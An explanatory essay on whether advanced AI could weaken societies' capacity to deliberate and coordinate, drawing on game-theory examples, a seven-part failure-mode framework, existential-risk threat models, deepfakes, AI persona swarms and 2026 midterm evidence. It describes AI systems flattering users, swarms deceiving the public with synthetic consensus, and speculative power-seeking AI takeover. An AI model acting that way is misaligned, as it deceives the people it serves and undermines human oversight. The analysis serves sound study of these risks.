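# Could advanced AI weaken humanity's capacity to deliberate and coordinate?

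## What would it mean for AI to weaken a society's capacity to deliberate and coordinate?

Coordination capacity is a society's ability to reach joint decisions, carry them out and keep to them over time. Vaccination campaigns, flood defences, arms control and climate policy all depend on it, as does handling any other danger that no household, firm or government can deal with alone. Much of this work happens through language, as people report, argue, promise, complain and explain themselves to one another. Since late 2022, companies have offered the public AI systems that produce fluent language on request. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) argues that such systems could have far-reaching political effects, citing the more than 100 billion words a day that ChatGPT was generating by 2024.

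Political scientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether those effects will weaken a society's capacity to coordinate. Pessimists expect AI to make it harder to agree on facts, argue productively and rely on promises. Societies need to do these things to deal with any large danger, so the damage would weaken their response to all such dangers. Optimists point out that the same systems can summarise disputes fairly, find positions that both sides accept and make agreements easier to reach.

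The claim covers three abilities, all of which a country needs to prepare for the next pandemic. Its citizens and officials have to deliberate, which means exchanging reasons about questions such as when closing schools does more good than harm, and revising their judgement when the evidence changes. They have to imagine futures other than a repeat of the last outbreak, because people can't argue for an option nobody has thought of. And they have to keep a joint commitment for decades, funding laboratories and stockpiles through many years without a pandemic, even though any one government would gain by cutting them.

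These abilities support one another, but they can fail separately. A country may debate well but consider only poor options, or it may settle on an excellent plan and abandon it after the next election. Evidence about one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, a finding that chatbots narrow the range of ideas in people's writing would be relevant to imagination, but it wouldn't show whether governments will keep their treaties.

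### Doubt and conflict of interest

People fail to act together for two different reasons. In a coordination problem, the parties want the same outcome but hold back because each doubts that the other will act. In a conflict of interest, they want different outcomes, and each would rather exploit the other's effort than match it. AI could affect each problem in a different way. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two problems differ.

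Two towns face each other across a river that floods. If each builds its half of a barrier, each gains 4 units of welfare. Half a barrier is useless, so a town that builds alone gets 0. A town that buys its own pumps instead gets 3, whatever its neighbour does.

| A town's payoff | Neighbour joins | Neighbour holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 3 | 3 |

Suppose each town estimates a probability p that its neighbour will join. Joining is then worth 4p on average and holding back is worth 3, so joining is rational only if p exceeds 75%. At 80% trust, joining is worth 3.2 and the town builds, but at 70% it is worth 2.8 and the town buys pumps. Both towns still like the barrier best, but a ten-point fall in trust has ended their cooperation, and each finishes with 3 when it could have had 4.

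A town may also back out because it thinks the other town has lost trust in it. Suppose someone circulates a forged recording in which the mayor of the east town mocks the project. The mayor knows it is fake, but if she thinks it has pushed the west town's trust down to 70%, she can work out that the west town will now buy pumps, and her best choice is to do the same. The towns have lost the common knowledge they need: each must know that both will build, know that the other knows it, and so on.

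Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. Suppose the town needs ten partners instead of one to join for the barrier to work, and that they decide independently. If the town is 98% confident in each partner, the chance that all ten join is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so it builds. If it is 97% confident, the chance is about 74%, just under the threshold, so it doesn't. A one-point drop in trust, too small for an opinion poll to detect reliably, is enough to stop the town from building.

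That fragility depends on how the parties design the plan. If the plan can succeed with one partner absent, 97% confidence in each partner gives a chance of nearly 97% that enough of them turn up, and the plan is no longer fragile. Raising the benefit also helps, since the two-town threshold would drop from 75% to 30% if the barrier were worth 10 to each town. A fall in trust from 95% to 85% changes nothing in the original case, because both figures are above the 75% threshold. Whether a given loss of trust does harm therefore depends on how close a society already was to its threshold, which surveys of trust do not measure.

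A conflict of interest works differently. Two countries share a fishing ground. If both respect a quota, each gets 4. If both overfish, each gets 3. If only one respects the quota, that country gets 0 and the other gets 5. Trust doesn't help here, because a country that is certain its neighbour will respect the quota still does better by overfishing (5 rather than 4). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and the barrier case a stag hunt. Enforcement does help. If inspectors reliably catch countries that overfish and fine them 2, overfishing yields 3 against a neighbour that respects the quota and 1 against one that doesn't. The fine turns the conflict into a coordination problem, in which respecting the quota is the better choice for any country that thinks its neighbour is more than 50% likely to do the same.

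AI could do damage in at least two ways. It could lower the parties' confidence in one another, which matters where they already want the same thing, or it could weaken the inspectors, courts and agencies that remove the incentive to cheat. Real disputes usually involve both doubt about the other side and conflicting interests. Better information and more honest conversation can resolve the doubt, but they may do little about the conflict and might even sharpen it by showing each side how far apart they are.

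### Government as a loop

The towns and the fishing countries already know what they want, but a society first has to work that out. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, gives the most detailed account of how AI could interfere with that process. It describes a risk to "collective self-determination", a society's capacity to "form shared judgments about common problems" and to act on them through accountable institutions. This capacity has a social component, in which citizens generate, contest and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political one, in which institutions register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. AI can damage either component or the connection between them.

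The Toronto-led group locates the damage using a model of government that political scientists developed in the 1960s. In this model, government is a loop with three stages. At the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, petitioning, suing, protesting or commenting on proposed rules. At the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies sort and weigh these inputs, then decide. At the feedback stage, institutions publish rulings, enforce policies and explain their decisions clearly enough for people to contest them and use them the next time they take part. The loop works only if the stages stay connected, so that inputs affect decisions and explanations make correction possible.

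In their simplest example, an agency invites comments on a new rule and checks everyone's identity, so that one person cannot pose as a thousand. Most commenters then have an AI system write their text. Agencies have long treated coherence, polish and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care, but those signs stop working once people can produce fluent prose without effort. The agency therefore misreads the public, even though there was no fraud, every comment is admissible and the AI systems worked as intended.

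The draft names seven failure modes. In belief homogenisation, people rely on similarly tuned models, which narrows the ideas they express in public. In belief reinforcement, private and flattering exchanges with AI harden what each user already thinks. Congested bureaucracy occurs when AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read, and epistemic flood occurs when plausible content is far easier to make than to check. In unauditable authority, nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision was made. In normative centralisation, governments that buy a model also take on its developer's values. In power concentration, institutions need citizens' labour and cooperation less, so they have less reason to answer to citizens. This last failure mode is where the draft overlaps with what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic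 and political roles.

Alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, helps with some of these more than others. A perfectly aligned model would still make it easy to swamp an agency, so congestion, flood and the concentration of power would persist. Homogenisation, reinforcement and normative centralisation are partly products of alignment training, which rewards safe and pleasing answers and builds in the developer's choices. Technical progress can still help directly with some of the seven, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept. Training that rewards flattery less would reduce reinforcement, and models that refuse to produce deceptive content would prevent the most blatant fakes, though not the wider flood of plausible material. A reliable check on whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning would reduce unauditable authority by restoring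 something like cross-examination, but the volume of decisions and the legal secrecy around models would remain obstacles.

This is a good account of possible failures, but it does not measure them. The group hold that all seven are already visible to varying degrees. Yet they leave for future research such questions as the volume at which a comment system's useful signal collapses and how a public's diversity of opinion changes once most people use the same model. The size of the danger largely depends on the answers. The long author list includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but it does not amount to an endorsement because, according to a note, co-authors need not agree with every claim.

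The framework also covers the three abilities unequally. It covers deliberation thoroughly and addresses imagination through homogenisation, which narrows how people define problems as well as the answers they give, but it hardly addresses endurance over time. A government could keep every stage of the loop working well, respond faithfully to its voters, and still drop a thirty-year commitment whenever their mood changed. Long-term commitment sometimes requires institutions that are deliberately slow to respond, and a model built around responsiveness does not easily account for them.

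### Why the claim belongs to catastrophic risk

Political troubles such as congested agencies and hardened opinions enter the literature on catastrophe as risk factors, a concept that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, most plainly through extinction. A risk factor raises the chance that some other danger will destroy that potential, or reduces people's ability to respond, but need not destroy it directly. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might leave humanity's prospects intact and still push the combatants towards building or using far worse weapons.

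Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI can lead to such a factor. Writing before ChatGPT, they mainly had in mind the recommender systems that decide what people see on social media. These systems favour material that provokes strong feeling, which increases polarisation and misinformation. Polarised voters elect representatives who are unwilling to compromise, and legislatures then struggle to pass laws against pressing dangers. The effect matters most when the outcome depends on how ordinary people behave. In a pandemic, quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if the public trusts the institutions that ask for them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see no significant effect on the dangers from asteroids and supervolcanoes beyond the general weakening of politics.

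A factor of this kind can matter even if its effect on each danger is small, because it acts on all of them at once. Suppose a society faces three unrelated dangers in a decade and has a 1% chance of failing to contain each. Its chance of at least one failure is about 3%. If weaker coordination raises each figure to 2%, the total rises to about 6%. These numbers are also invented, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give none. They deliberately leave aside the ways AI might improve the response, so their argument identifies a possible harm but doesn't establish AI's net effect.

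Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how this weakening could lead to existential catastrophe. She contrasts the familiar "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes catastrophe in one abrupt event, with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience over a long period until a shock triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her illustration is set in 2035, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. Distrust left by earlier disinformation obstructs attempts to restore order, governments absorbed in their own crises cannot mount a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without these failures of coordination, the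 attack would have caused a severe but temporary crisis.

Loss of coordination is even more central to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). The paper's model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the whole is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The argument rests mainly on the second claim, which Bales defends by describing how AI could weaken society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract and produce unrest. Dealing with AI's harms could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. People whose wealth shields them from the damage would have less reason to act. Disinformation, together with change too fast for most people to follow, could leave citizens ignorant or isolated in separate bubbles.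 Only this last route directly involves deliberation, so a society could conceivably deliberate well and still lose its capacity to respond through exhaustion or inequality.

Bales sketches three ways a weakened society could end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual shift of control to competing AI systems that no one steers, and a takeover by power-seeking AI systems. He calls all three speculative. He aims to show that the scenario deserves study, and he concentrates on cases in which things go badly. But he notes in footnotes that a dramatic accident might prompt careful regulation and so prevent other harms, and that AI inside government might raise the state's capacity instead of lowering it.

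*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), the newest of these accounts, places loss of coordination at a fixed point in a sequence of failures. A local failure spreads through connected systems such as electricity, communications and logistics, and later failures then hamper the repair of earlier ones. At that point a society may still have the equipment, experts and knowledge it needs but be unable to bring them together. The paper also warns that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or sources of information, so the number of safeguards is a poor guide to safety.

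### Does weaker coordination lead to catastrophe?

The argument has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: AI reduces a society's capacity to coordinate, the reduced capacity lets a danger grow into a catastrophe, and the catastrophe becomes permanent.

The best evidence for the middle link is COVID-19, on which Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen all draw. It supports the link fairly well, since misinformation about vaccines circulated, emergencies crowded out other business, and a local outbreak disrupted the whole world. But it also counts against the final link, because civilisation survived even though the pandemic reached every country and the response was patchy and often quarrelsome. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. That explains why a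 shock would now spread further and faster, but not why recovery would be impossible, and connection also lets societies get help, spare parts and vaccines from elsewhere.

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the accounting that any such argument has to satisfy:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is a permanent existential outcome, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI has helped to cause, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss after C. The last term covers outcomes that arrive without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Weaker coordination could raise P(C), because disruptions would spread further before anyone stopped them, and it could lower Q, because rebuilding also takes coordination. The effect of a higher P(C) depends heavily on Q. If P(C) doubles from 1% to 2%, the first term rises from one in 10,000 to two in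 10,000 when Q is 99%, and from one in 200 to one in 100 when Q is 50%. Nobody has measured Q, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their formula is bookkeeping and does not explain causes. This evidence makes it plausible that weaker coordination would lead to more frequent and more damaging disasters, but the argument that it would lead to an existential outcome rests on scenarios.

Another objection to the first step of the argument is that societies adapt. They developed new procedures and forms of oversight after the printing press and again after the internet, and they may do so for AI without any grand plan. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that the time available may have shrunk from decades to years, and that AI could erode the political and organisational capacity that adaptation depends on. Their point about time is strong, but their point about erosion holds only if AI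 does damage faster than societies can repair it, which objectors deny.

The word "weaken" is also ambiguous. A society's capacity to coordinate could fall in absolute terms, so that it handles a drought or an epidemic worse than it did twenty years earlier. Or that capacity could grow, but more slowly than the demands AI places on it. Surveys and case studies might then show steady improvement while the margin of safety shrank. Much of the worry about the speed of AI development concerns this relative shortfall, and evidence that institutions perform as well as ever would not resolve that worry.

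### Benefits, and coordination worth preventing

*The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* after a 2024 preprint, is the most prominent statement of the view that AI could both harm and help democracy. The paper divides AI's effects into epistemic ones, on citizens' ability to make informed choices; material ones, on mechanisms such as elections; and foundational ones, on the principles on which democracy rests. The preprint pairs each class of challenge with an opportunity. The opportunities Summerfield and colleagues list include educating citizens and learning from them, strengthening public discourse and helping people find common ground.

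A simple verdict is hard to reach because the harms and benefits share a cause. Making good text easier to produce helps a tenant with little schooling file a clear complaint, but it also lets a lobbyist file ten thousand of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that making such tasks easier creates new weaknesses but may also make new kinds of institution possible. In the example of the two towns, an easy and trustworthy way for each to check the other's progress would raise trust from 70% to 80% as effectively as the forged recording lowered it. AI agents that bargain for their owners might make such checks routine.

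More coordination is not always better, either. Firms in a cartel coordinate to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Officers planning a coup are in the same position as the towns on the river, since each will move only if he is confident enough that the others will join him, and the public is safer while they lack that confidence. A technology that made promises among strangers more reliable would help them too. The Toronto definition excludes such cases by requiring that a society act through accountable institutions, which neither a cartel nor a junta does. Bales notes that AI might first leave a state too weak to defend itself, which could allow an authoritarian coup, and that the new regime could then have a great deal of capacity. Without the accountability requirement, an index that measured only how well a state carries out its decisions would count this as a recovery.

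## Can people still establish shared facts and see what others think?

People facing a common danger need to roughly agree on what has happened and to know whether enough others are ready to act. AI could make either harder. Forged or disputed evidence can leave people disagreeing about the facts, and even when they agree, a false picture of public opinion can keep them from knowing it.

Misjudging what others think can block joint action even when everyone is well informed. In an invented example, a hundred households live on a street that floods. All of them have read and believe the same engineer's report, and 80 would like to share the cost of a pump. The scheme needs 60 households to sign up, and each one that signs pays a fee, which it loses if the scheme fails. A household therefore signs only if it expects at least 60 to do so. If the street's online forum gives the impression that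 about 40 support the pump, nobody signs, and the empty list seems to confirm that support was low. A second engineer's report wouldn't change this, because everyone already believes the first. The households need a public count of supporters, so that each can see that 80 support the pump and know that the others have seen it too.

### The cost of checking

The verification gap is the difference in effort between producing plausible content and checking it, which is harder. If a newsroom can check 20 claims a day and 200 doubtful ones arrive, it can check only a tenth of them, or a fifth if it doubles its staff. Social media companies that filter posts have a similar problem. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, points out in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) that a propagandist can keep altering a post slightly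 until a version gets through. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 variants has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it.

Checking also takes time, and a fake may do harm before anyone has checked it. After immigration enforcement agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, AI-generated images and videos of events that never happened spread within hours, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. One fake image showed Pretti on his knees with a pistol at his head. Mainstream news organisations and at least one US lawmaker shared it, so even people whose job includes checking missed the fake.

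Most readers never check claims themselves. They rely on the publisher's reputation, which takes almost no effort and works well as long as reputable publishers are careful. Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* how Iranian operatives exploited this habit. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories, and legitimate small and medium-sized outlets published some of them. OpenAI reported the operation in October 2026, about fifteen months after the first articles appeared.

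### Swarms and the appearance of agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, describes a more serious threat than invented reporters with names and careers. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and work across several platforms.

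Older networks of automated accounts, or bots, mostly gained attention by repeating the same material on fixed schedules, and investigators caught them by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. AI personas can each have their own face, slang, posting hours and history of small talk, which removes most of that similarity. One operator could run thousands of them, try out many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best. The personas could also spend months posing as ordinary members of a group before the operator used them for politics.

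To create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of widespread agreement, the swarm would first map a social network and find communities open to its message. It would then present the same claim to each community in the language its members use, and its personas would like one another's posts so that the platform's ranking system showed them to more people. Users would see seemingly unrelated groups reach the same view, assume most people held it, and move towards it. Some would repeat the claim, so real people would be spreading it along with the personas.

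The deception works because agreement between independent people is evidence. If ten independent voices are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all ten agree, an undecided reader should become about 98% confident in their answer (the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1). If one operator controls all ten, the reader has heard only one opinion and should be at most 60% confident.

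Groups lose accuracy in the same way. The "wisdom of crowds" is the finding that the average of many people's estimates can beat an expert's, because individual errors cancel out. They cancel only if they are independent. For n people whose errors have a typical size σ and a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

If a hundred people make estimates that are each typically off by 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by 1. If a common influence raises the correlation between their errors to 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.6, no better than the average of five independent people. Adding a million more people would barely help, because the error can't fall below about 4.5. Fake personas could produce that correlation by nudging everyone in the same direction, but newspapers,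 friends and celebrities do this too, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that social media had made people's judgments less independent before AI arrived.

Some of this has already happened. Language models can already write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people. Operators also appear to be trying to influence the models themselves. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for the software that gathers training data. But Schroeder and colleagues describe the ways swarms could harm democracy as "conditional claims that may materialize". They present no case in which a largely autonomous swarm convinced a population that a minority view was the majority view.

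Operations that investigators exposed before the US midterm elections of November 2026 looked more like the older kind. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) describes three China-linked groups of accounts on X that got most of their attention from their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, with more than 1,000 bots to boost them. Investigators are most likely to find the clumsiest operations, so these cases don't rule out subtler ones. This also makes the swarm hypothesis hard to refute, which is a good reason to support the article's call for platforms to give independent researchers more data.

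Even a failed swarm of fake personas could do some harm. Once people know that such personas exist, they may mistake a real popular movement for a fake one or dismiss a real opponent as a bot, so some operators may welcome being exposed. Others could use swarms to harass journalists and officials until they withdraw from public life, which would remove real voices from the debate without persuading anyone. People who no longer trust open platforms may move to private groups, where conversation is often better but they see less of what the rest of the country thinks.

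Schroeder and colleagues propose several layers of defence:

- Platforms would monitor traffic continuously for unnatural coordination, subject to public audits. This avoids asking anyone to rule on what is true, but a swarm can learn to imitate a grassroots campaign, and a real campaign may look suspicious.
- Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms. Attackers could file false reports to turn the shields against legitimate speakers.
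- Cryptographic credentials would show that a person stands behind an account, ideally without revealing who. Many people lack identity documents, however, and thieves can hijack verified accounts.
- An international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.
- Platforms would stop paying for swarm-driven content and discount fake engagement in their rankings, which would cut the profits of firms that sell manipulation.

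They also consider openly labelled AI agents that would answer propaganda, but think these may be the most dangerous option because a government could use them against dissent. Of the proposals, credentials look the most useful for restoring an accurate view of opinion, since they would help show how many separate people are speaking. However, a person with a genuine credential could still post text written by an AI system.

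### The liar's dividend

Forgery also gives people a new way to deny real evidence. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person incriminated by a genuine recording can call it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order may claim that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if it doesn't convince the judges, because he can make it in a sentence, while the prosecution may need forensic experts to answer it.

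*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem of inference. Its size is one minus the probability that a recording is genuine, given what the audience can observe about it. One thing an audience could observe is a digital signature, a code attached to a recording that a forger cannot reproduce. In a simple version of the calculation, a share f of the recordings in circulation are fake, the rest are genuine, and a share s of the genuine ones carry signatures. The probability that an unsigned recording is genuine is then

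(1 − f)(1 − s) / [(1 − f)(1 − s) + f]

If 10% of recordings are fake and none carry signatures, any recording is 90% likely to be genuine, and the dividend, which is the chance that it is fake, is 10%. If 80% of genuine recordings are then signed, the dividend on those falls to zero. An unsigned recording becomes 64% likely to be genuine, so the dividend on it rises to 36%. Signatures therefore benefit broadcasters who adopt them, but they could hurt a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone, because the same footage becomes easier to deny.

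*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on whether audiences grant liars this benefit. Its five studies, with more than 15,000 American adults, presented real scandals involving four politicians, followed by a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Some statements stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others accused opponents of a smear. When people had read about the scandal, both approaches won the politician more support than silence or an apology did. The approaches mostly failed when people had watched the scandal on video, though accusing opponents worked in one study. The denials did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. In a further test, a fact-check could erase the politician's gains.

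Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the finding on video was premature, partly because many of the American participants already knew the clips. In early 2024 they showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring through a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

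The gap is large, but part of it may reflect what the politician lost by apologizing, since an apology confirms the accusation. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't separate that loss from the benefit of lying. Grohmann and colleagues also estimate that believing the clip to be fake accounted for only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points. As in the American studies, the lie did not change general trust in the media.

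In the same study, even participants who had read one politician's apology rated the genuine clip at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided about whether it was manipulated. Being asked about manipulation may have made them suspicious. Still, if viewers are unsure whether a video is real even after the person in it has admitted to what it shows, video no longer gives them much evidence of what happened.

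### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Deepfakes, synthetic recordings of people saying or doing things they never did, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but had less influence than many people had feared. According to the fact-checking service PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized part in spreading misinformation in the American election, because most bad actors kept to older methods such as staged or misleadingly labelled pictures.

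American campaigns then greatly increased their use of the technology. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. For the 2026 midterms it found at least $187 million, over 90% of it supporting Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers find the ads through press reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. Both totals are therefore undercounts, because they leave out any ads that nobody recognises as AI.

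Democrats won by a landslide, roughly in line with the polls. Two of the winning Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, had been favourite targets of the ads. The ads did not rescue the candidates who relied on them, but the results can't show how those candidates would have done without them, because one party bought nearly all the ads in a year when voters were turning against it. A proper test would show an ad to randomly chosen voters and compare them with voters who had not seen it. The conclusion that the ads failed rests largely on strategists' opinions. Earlier in the campaign, strategists and other experts thought such ads seemed to be working, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

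Much of the advertising also did little to test whether forgeries can deceive viewers, because it was too absurd to fool anyone. One ad put El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. A more realistic ad showed a synthetic Talarico reading out posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, above a small "AI generated" label. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others. If he is right, the 2026 results will be a weak guide to that election.

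These results fit an argument researchers made long before the midterms, that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People who want to believe the worst of their opponents could always find material, so a cheaper or more realistic fake adds little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research showing that exposure to earlier fake news was concentrated among people who were already persuaded, and that its persuasive effect was small. In the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute that partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI removes. But if the real obstacle was low demand, AI won't remove it.

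The demand argument is strong on whether fakes change what people believe about events or how they vote, but it applies less well to whether fakes make people misjudge what others think. People may seek out stories that flatter their side, but they form their sense of others' opinions from whatever they happen to see. Election results don't show whether this is happening, because a voter can badly misjudge public opinion and still vote as before. Courts and newsrooms also still have to examine forgeries, even if demand for them is weak.

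AI may do slower damage by eroding trust. About 61% of Americans worried that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the greater threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which would not show up in election results. That is plausible, but people can worry about deepfakes without losing trust in institutions. The liar's dividend experiments also found little sign that a single false denial reduces trust in the media, though they could not test the effect of years of such denials.

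### AI as a source of news and as a fact-checker

Voters also get facts directly from AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Another survey, reported by The Standard, found that about 40% of voters had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine. Counting only chatbot users therefore understates how many people get election information from AI.

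The broadest test of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20% (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. One assistant still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

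A true answer could still count toward the 45% if it credited the wrong outlet. The assistants were also improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that significant problems affected 51% of answers in an earlier BBC study and 37% in the comparable later results. The models tested are now more than a year out of date, but newer ones still make mistakes. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

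AI tools appear much more accurate when the question has a fixed, well-documented answer. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found chatbots and AI search summaries accurate about 92 to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, though less so in Spanish. Lists that keep changing are harder for them to get right. In a study that CyberScoop describes, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Such an omission can be worse than an obvious error because nothing in the answer prompts the voter to look further.

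Chatbots have also become fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the think-tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested models with misleading election claims and found that none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. Muse Spark instead hedged in 22% of its answers, and Gemini in 18%. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the false premise. The Pravda network and similar networks had therefore not planted that story successfully. A year earlier, the rating company NewsGuard had found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, so this ability may be recent and may not last.

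AI makes it easier to check claims that someone has already investigated, since a reader can now compare a rumour with the published record in seconds. It helps much less with new recordings. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. In the first hours after a shooting, when a check would be most valuable, there is no published record to compare an eyewitness clip with.

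Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checkers with context notes that users write. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, told Biometric Update that these notes cannot keep up with deepfakes, though his firm sells an alternative. In 2025, X began letting AI systems draft notes, which should speed up the writing but not the approval. A note appears on a post only after human contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful, and a large number of drafts could slow approval further. The rating system also depends on contributors being separate people with their own views. Someone running fake accounts that appeared to hold different views could get misleading notes approved and accurate ones blocked.

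## What happens to disagreement when people form opinions with chatbots?

Context notes on X and corrections in newspapers are public, so anyone who thinks one is wrong can object where other readers will see it. A chatbot's answer to a question about immigration usually reaches only one person, who has to notice anything misleading in it without other readers' help.

### A conversation nobody else hears

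A chatbot can answer a user's objection within seconds, whereas a newspaper columnist writes the same argument for all readers and rarely learns what their objections were. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, an article about medical advice, explains how chatbots also differ from search engines. A search engine ranks competing pages for the user to compare, while a chatbot merges them into a single account, reconciles their disagreements, fits the explanation to the information it has about the user and suggests what to do next. The user can't easily see what the chatbot left out.

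When an argument moves into private conversations, people who recognize a false claim lose the chance to correct it in front of others. As a hypothetical example, suppose a false claim about a housing law convinces everyone except the one person in twenty who knows better. At a public meeting of 100 randomly chosen people, there is a more than 99% chance that someone present can correct the claim. If each person who knows better has only a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance that someone corrects it is still about 92%. In 100 private conversations, about five people reject the claim, and the other 95 don't hear their reasons.

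Private persuasion is much older than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that canvassers talk to people on their doorsteps and that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. It also notes that people bring chatbots into political arguments on social media, where others can contest the answers. The loss of public scrutiny therefore depends on how people use chatbots, as well as on what chatbots can do.

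### How far a conversation moves people

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after they talk to a model. The effect is the difference, in points, between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

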